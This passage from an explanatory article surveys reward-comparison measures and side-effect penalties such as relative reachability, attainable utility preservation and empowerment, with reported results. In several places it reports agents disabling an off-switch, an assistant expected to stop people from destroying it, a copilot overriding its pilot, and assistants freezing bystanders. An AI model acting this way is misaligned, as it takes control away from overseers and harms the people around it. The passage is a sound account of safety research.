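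C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. If R consists only of shaping, the average equals Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) and cancels R exactly. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

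EPIC ignores differences in scale, shift and shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes all three as preserving the best policy, but a shift does so only if runs never end. Adding 5 to the reward for every step before the treasure kept the agent at the door, but EPIC is designed to ignore an added constant.

A bigger difficulty is that drawing S and S′ independently produces impossible steps. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward was not trained on such steps, so the scores it gives them are arbitrary. Their measure, DARD, uses the same correction but draws next states from a model of the dynamics, so it compares rewards only on steps that are possible or nearly so.

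Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that was correct, apart from shaping, on possible steps and random on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC, almost as far as an unrelated reward. Agents trained on it did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward. In a robot-arm task, agents scored 33 when trained on a reward learned from comparisons and 82 when trained on one learned from numerical labels. The reward learned from comparisons was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC, while DARD correctly placed the one learned from numerical labels closer.

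But that distance of 0 is reassuring only while the dynamics stay the same. The reward still contains the random numbers, and they will matter if a change makes those steps possible. EPIC's 0.64 would then be a useful warning. DARD can also miss rare events that are already possible. If its model of traffic never produces a collision and the recordings contain none, it may fail to distinguish two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions. DARD also becomes sensitive to noise when all the steps available from a state have similar rewards, as often happens when a robot moves only slightly at each step.

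A small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee safety either. Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits the loss from training on the wrong reward, but *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of this type is sound. A loss that is small relative to the largest values in a reward can still equal everything the agent could have gained. A designer who expects the dynamics to change can use both measures and also retrain an agent under the changes that seem most likely.

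### Does a reward have to transfer?

Many rewards are used in only one environment, and Wulfe and colleagues argue that in many physical settings the dynamics are unlikely to change much between training and use. Skalse and colleagues' results support this objection. In a fixed environment, most kinds of data they studied contain enough information to find the best policy, so the remaining ambiguity does no harm. One exception is error-free comparisons when outcomes are random. We can learn from these that someone prefers 10 to 6 and 6 to 0, but not whether they would take a sure 6 over an even chance of 10 or 0.

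The objection holds for rewards that differ from the true reward only by shaping, including the exact optimal advantage. It doesn't hold for a reward that contains value itself, because such a reward can trap an agent even in the environment where people gave their judgements. The objection also requires that nothing in the environment's dynamics change. Other drivers are part of a self-driving car's dynamics, for example, and they may drive differently once they get used to the car.

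If the dynamics won't change, a designer with good demonstrations may not need to recover a reward at all. In Fu and colleagues' tests on the healthy ant, GAIL, which copies the expert's behaviour without recovering a usable reward, scored 1,359, compared with 1,239 for AIRL and 1,538 for the expert.

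## Can keeping options reachable be part of what people want?

A wall across the passage to the treasure should not change the learned reward unless people care about the wall itself. The owner of the house may well care, because she might want the treasure next year even though she has no use for it this year. An agent that bricks up the passage while tidying takes that option from her. Part of what she wants, then, is for the treasure to stay reachable.

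### Choosing a menu before knowing the taste

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a set of options and later pick one thing from it. Someone with a preference for flexibility finds a set at least as good as any of its subsets, and may like two sets combined better than either alone. The usual explanation is that she doesn't yet know what she will want. The worth of a menu is then

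Σ (probability of a taste) × (worth of the menu's best option to that taste), summed over tastes

Suppose she is equally likely to have either of two tastes. With the first, the treasure is worth 10 to her and the biscuits in the kitchen are worth 0. With the second, these values are swapped. Although she will pick only one, a menu of both has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, while either alone has an expected value of 5. An agent that bricks up the passage to save itself 1 unit of effort therefore lowers her expected value by 5.

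Under the formula, an option has no value in itself. A third option that neither taste ranks first adds nothing, and the spare option would also add nothing if the owner were sure of her taste. A bigger menu is not always better, either. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, as a dieter might prefer a house without biscuits.

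Existing models of choices between menus also can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is, as Sadowski (2009) notes in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*. For example, these models can't distinguish a 50% chance of wanting something worth 10 from a 25% chance of wanting something worth 20.

### Tasks that nobody has set yet

The best argument for putting reachability in an agent's objective applies the same reasoning to tasks. A designer can describe today's task but not everything people will ask for afterwards, and the agent will start tomorrow's task in whatever state it leaves behind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, therefore add a bonus for being able to do later tasks:

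bonus in state s = β × D × Σ F(i) × (average of γᴺ), summed over possible goals i

N is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach goal i from s, F(i) is the probability that i is the next task, and β is the weight on future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as equally likely to be the next goal.

The factor D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Without D, the bonus would add the options' full value at every step, which could do the same harm as conflation. If γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a state's options are worth 9, D reduces the bonus to 0.9 a step before the task ends, so an agent that never finishes receives a discounted total of 9. It gets the same 9 for finishing if that leaves its options open. The agent therefore gains by stalling only if finishing destroys options worth more than the task's own reward.

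The bonus also gives the agent a reason to interfere with people. If someone is about to eat a plate of sushi, every later task that involves the sushi will become impossible, so the agent gains by taking the plate away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by giving credit for a later task only as far as it would have been reachable if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the outcome of every action is certain.

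### Penalising lost states

In such environments the corrected bonus creates the same incentives as an earlier proposal, relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Write R(x; y) for the average of γᴺ on the best route from x to y. The agent's reward becomes

task reward − β × average over all states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

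The baseline is a state to which the agent's current state is compared. Suppose a robot can push a box into a corner, which puts 40 of 100 states permanently out of reach, or take a route two steps longer that loses only 5. Without discounting, the average loss of reachability is 0.40 for the shorter route and 0.05 for the longer one. If each step reduces the reward by 1 and the penalty applies once, the robot takes the longer route when 0.35β exceeds 2, so the penalty weight β must be above about 5.7. A cruder penalty based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline would be 1 for both routes, because neither push can be exactly undone.

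Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grids. The table gives results for the discounted version, on a scale where 0 is the unsafe behaviour and 1 is the best possible.

| Test | No penalty | Baseline: starting state | Baseline: never having acted | Baseline: skipping the last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a diner's sushi on the conveyor belt | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
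| Rescue a vase from the belt | 0.98 | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
| Keep a box out of the corner | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

The 0 for the vase comes from an agent that took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counted as a deviation.

The approach in the last column fails in a case from the 2020 paper. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the "never having acted" baseline after all.

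They also chose β separately for each test, by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. The results show that a good β exists for each grid, but not how a designer could find it without those scores.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that designers will get the reward wrong at first and correct it later, so the agent should stay able to pursue the corrected version. Nobody knows what that will be, but a broken machine gets in the way of many goals at once. The agent therefore protects its ability to pursue some arbitrary ones:

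reward = task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Each Qᵢ is the best action-value under an auxiliary reward i, and "nothing" means taking no action. Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random and found that five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box test.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, it penalises gains in ability as much as losses. Penalising gains is useful when the agent has an off-switch. Disabling the switch keeps the agent able to pursue everything, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In tests on five small grids, AUP behaved well in all of them, relative reachability in three, and an agent without a penalty in two. A version of AUP that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test.

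A version that compared actions one step ahead did too. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now counts as a change of 1 instead of 250 (with γ = 0.996, and before the division). To measure the real change, the agent needs a model of what happens if it keeps doing nothing.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which living cells spread and die. The agent had to create or remove certain cells, and side effects were disturbances to green cells, which did not affect its reward. With a single auxiliary reward, learned from random exploration, the AUP agent caused 39% as many side effects as an unpenalised agent on the most chaotic task and earned 11% more reward. On the other three tasks it caused about 28%, 63% and 75% as many, and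 it earned less reward than the unpenalised agent on the task where the figure was 63%.

Increasing λ made the agent more cautious until it stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the agent runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

### Widening what a person can do

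Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent can do, which is only a stand-in for what people can do. Empowerment can directly measure what a person can do. In its original form, it is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the state that follows, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that state. A person choosing between two buttons that open different rooms has 1 bit of empowerment. If both buttons open the same room, or each opens a room at random, the person has 0 bits.

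Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, train an assistant on

general reward + c × the person's empowerment

so that it can help without guessing the person's goal. In one simulation, heavy blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates always succeeded if the true goal was one of them, but only 55% of the time if it wasn't, and 50% of the time if it considered every square. It sometimes put a block on the goal itself. The empowering assistant succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for the well-informed one.

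Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that couldn't see the landing site. They replaced empowerment with an easier-to-compute measure, the spread of positions the craft might drift to. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this bonus and 17% without it. When the bonus's weight, c, was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground.

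Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the idea work in larger environments by using contrastive learning to estimate

Σ γᵗ × average of log [P(later state | state, person's action) / P(later state | state)]

This "effective empowerment" uses the person's actual habits instead of the best possible ones, which makes it easier to estimate. But someone who always presses the left button scores 0 for the two buttons, even though she could still reach the other room. The measure can therefore undervalue the options of a person who has made up her mind.

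They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate human players. The table shows average reward.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

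The gains are real, but the competition was weak, since neither rival clearly beat an assistant that moved at random.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding. The assistant learns to write only the code that is easy to predict and leaves design decisions to the programmer.

### Which options count?

All these measures depend on which options matter, and the simplest choice is to weight every option equally. A fence around a pit then counts as a loss, because it puts the bottom of the pit out of reach. The number of options also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the state records the position of every book on a shelf, the arrangements of books may outnumber all the other options in the house.

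Empowerment doesn't track which options have been lost. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could destroy the sushi and replace it with a vase without changing empowerment. Relative reachability would count the loss.

Myers and colleagues prove a link between empowerment and what people want. If the person chooses fairly sensibly, can reach every state and looks far enough ahead, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for her average reward. But that average runs over all possible rewards, spread evenly across states, so the result guarantees little for a person with one particular aim. Their counterexample is a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having a child for that reason.

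The obvious fix is to weight the options, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback. But those weights are preferences, which these methods were meant to avoid having to learn. Rough weights may be enough to protect a vase, though, which would make the problem easier. The success of five random rewards supports this, but only in small grids where one obvious accident was possible.

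### When one person's options shrink another's

An assistant that gives its user more options may leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 random 5-by-5 grids. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random.

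| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises user's empowerment | Assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

This definition counts any loss, however small, so the rates near half are less alarming than they sound, but the 96% rate is harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes them. The empowering assistant already expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less reason to do this. Assistants that serve one person can therefore harm bystanders whatever their objective, but in these grids the most powerful assistants did less harm when they maximised empowerment.

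The assistant caused some of the harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment helped in about half the layouts where the bystander had been harmed, but it significantly reduced the user's reward.

A sum can still sacrifice one person for another. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead combine people's power, measured in bits, as

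P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power), summed over people

Suppose the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, and the assistant could raise the user to 10 bits by reducing the bystander to 0. Their total would rise from 2 bits to 10. With ξ = 1, P would fall from 0 to about −0.001, so the assistant slightly prefers to leave things alone. With ξ = 2, P would fall from 1 to 0, so the preference is clear.

Their measure of power also allows for human error. It counts the goals a person could attain, with more weight on those she would attain reliably, so the assistant doesn't overwhelm her with choices she would get wrong. Heitzig and Potham expect the assistant usually to let people pause it but, unfortunately, to prevent them from destroying it, because losing its help permanently would reduce their options. AUP discourages that kind of resistance by penalising gains as well as losses. Heitzig and Potham's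 conclusions come from proofs and informal arguments about simple situations, and they have not yet tested a trained agent.

### A term that somebody wrote down

The owner's wish to keep the passage open could enter an agent's objective in two ways. A designer could add one of these terms, or a reward model could learn the wish from her comparisons, which is how the door in the first example got its 2.9. The two may look alike until someone bricks up the passage. A reachability term computed from the current layout would then change at once, but the learned 2.9 would not.

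A written term also has a weight that people can debate. An engineer who suspects that λ is making an agent too timid can lower λ and retrain the agent. Nobody can adjust the 2.9 this way, because the network doesn't store the door's usefulness separately from its appeal.

An explicit term can still become inaccurate. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues froze the auxiliary action-values before training the agent on the penalty, so those estimates would have gone out of date if the game's rules had changed. But an engineer would have known which network to retrain.

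A designer can't count on human ratings to supply a reward term for keeping options reachable, because a user can be pleased with a reply that leaves her less able to decide for herself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that training for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment.

Learning a reward from the owner's preferences and also penalizing lost options risks counting the same wish twice. If the owner prefers clips that end with the passage open, the learned reward already includes that preference, and a penalty for closing the passage counts it again. The designer can avoid this by comparing only clips that end in the same state, then adding a reachability term with a weight the owner has agreed to.
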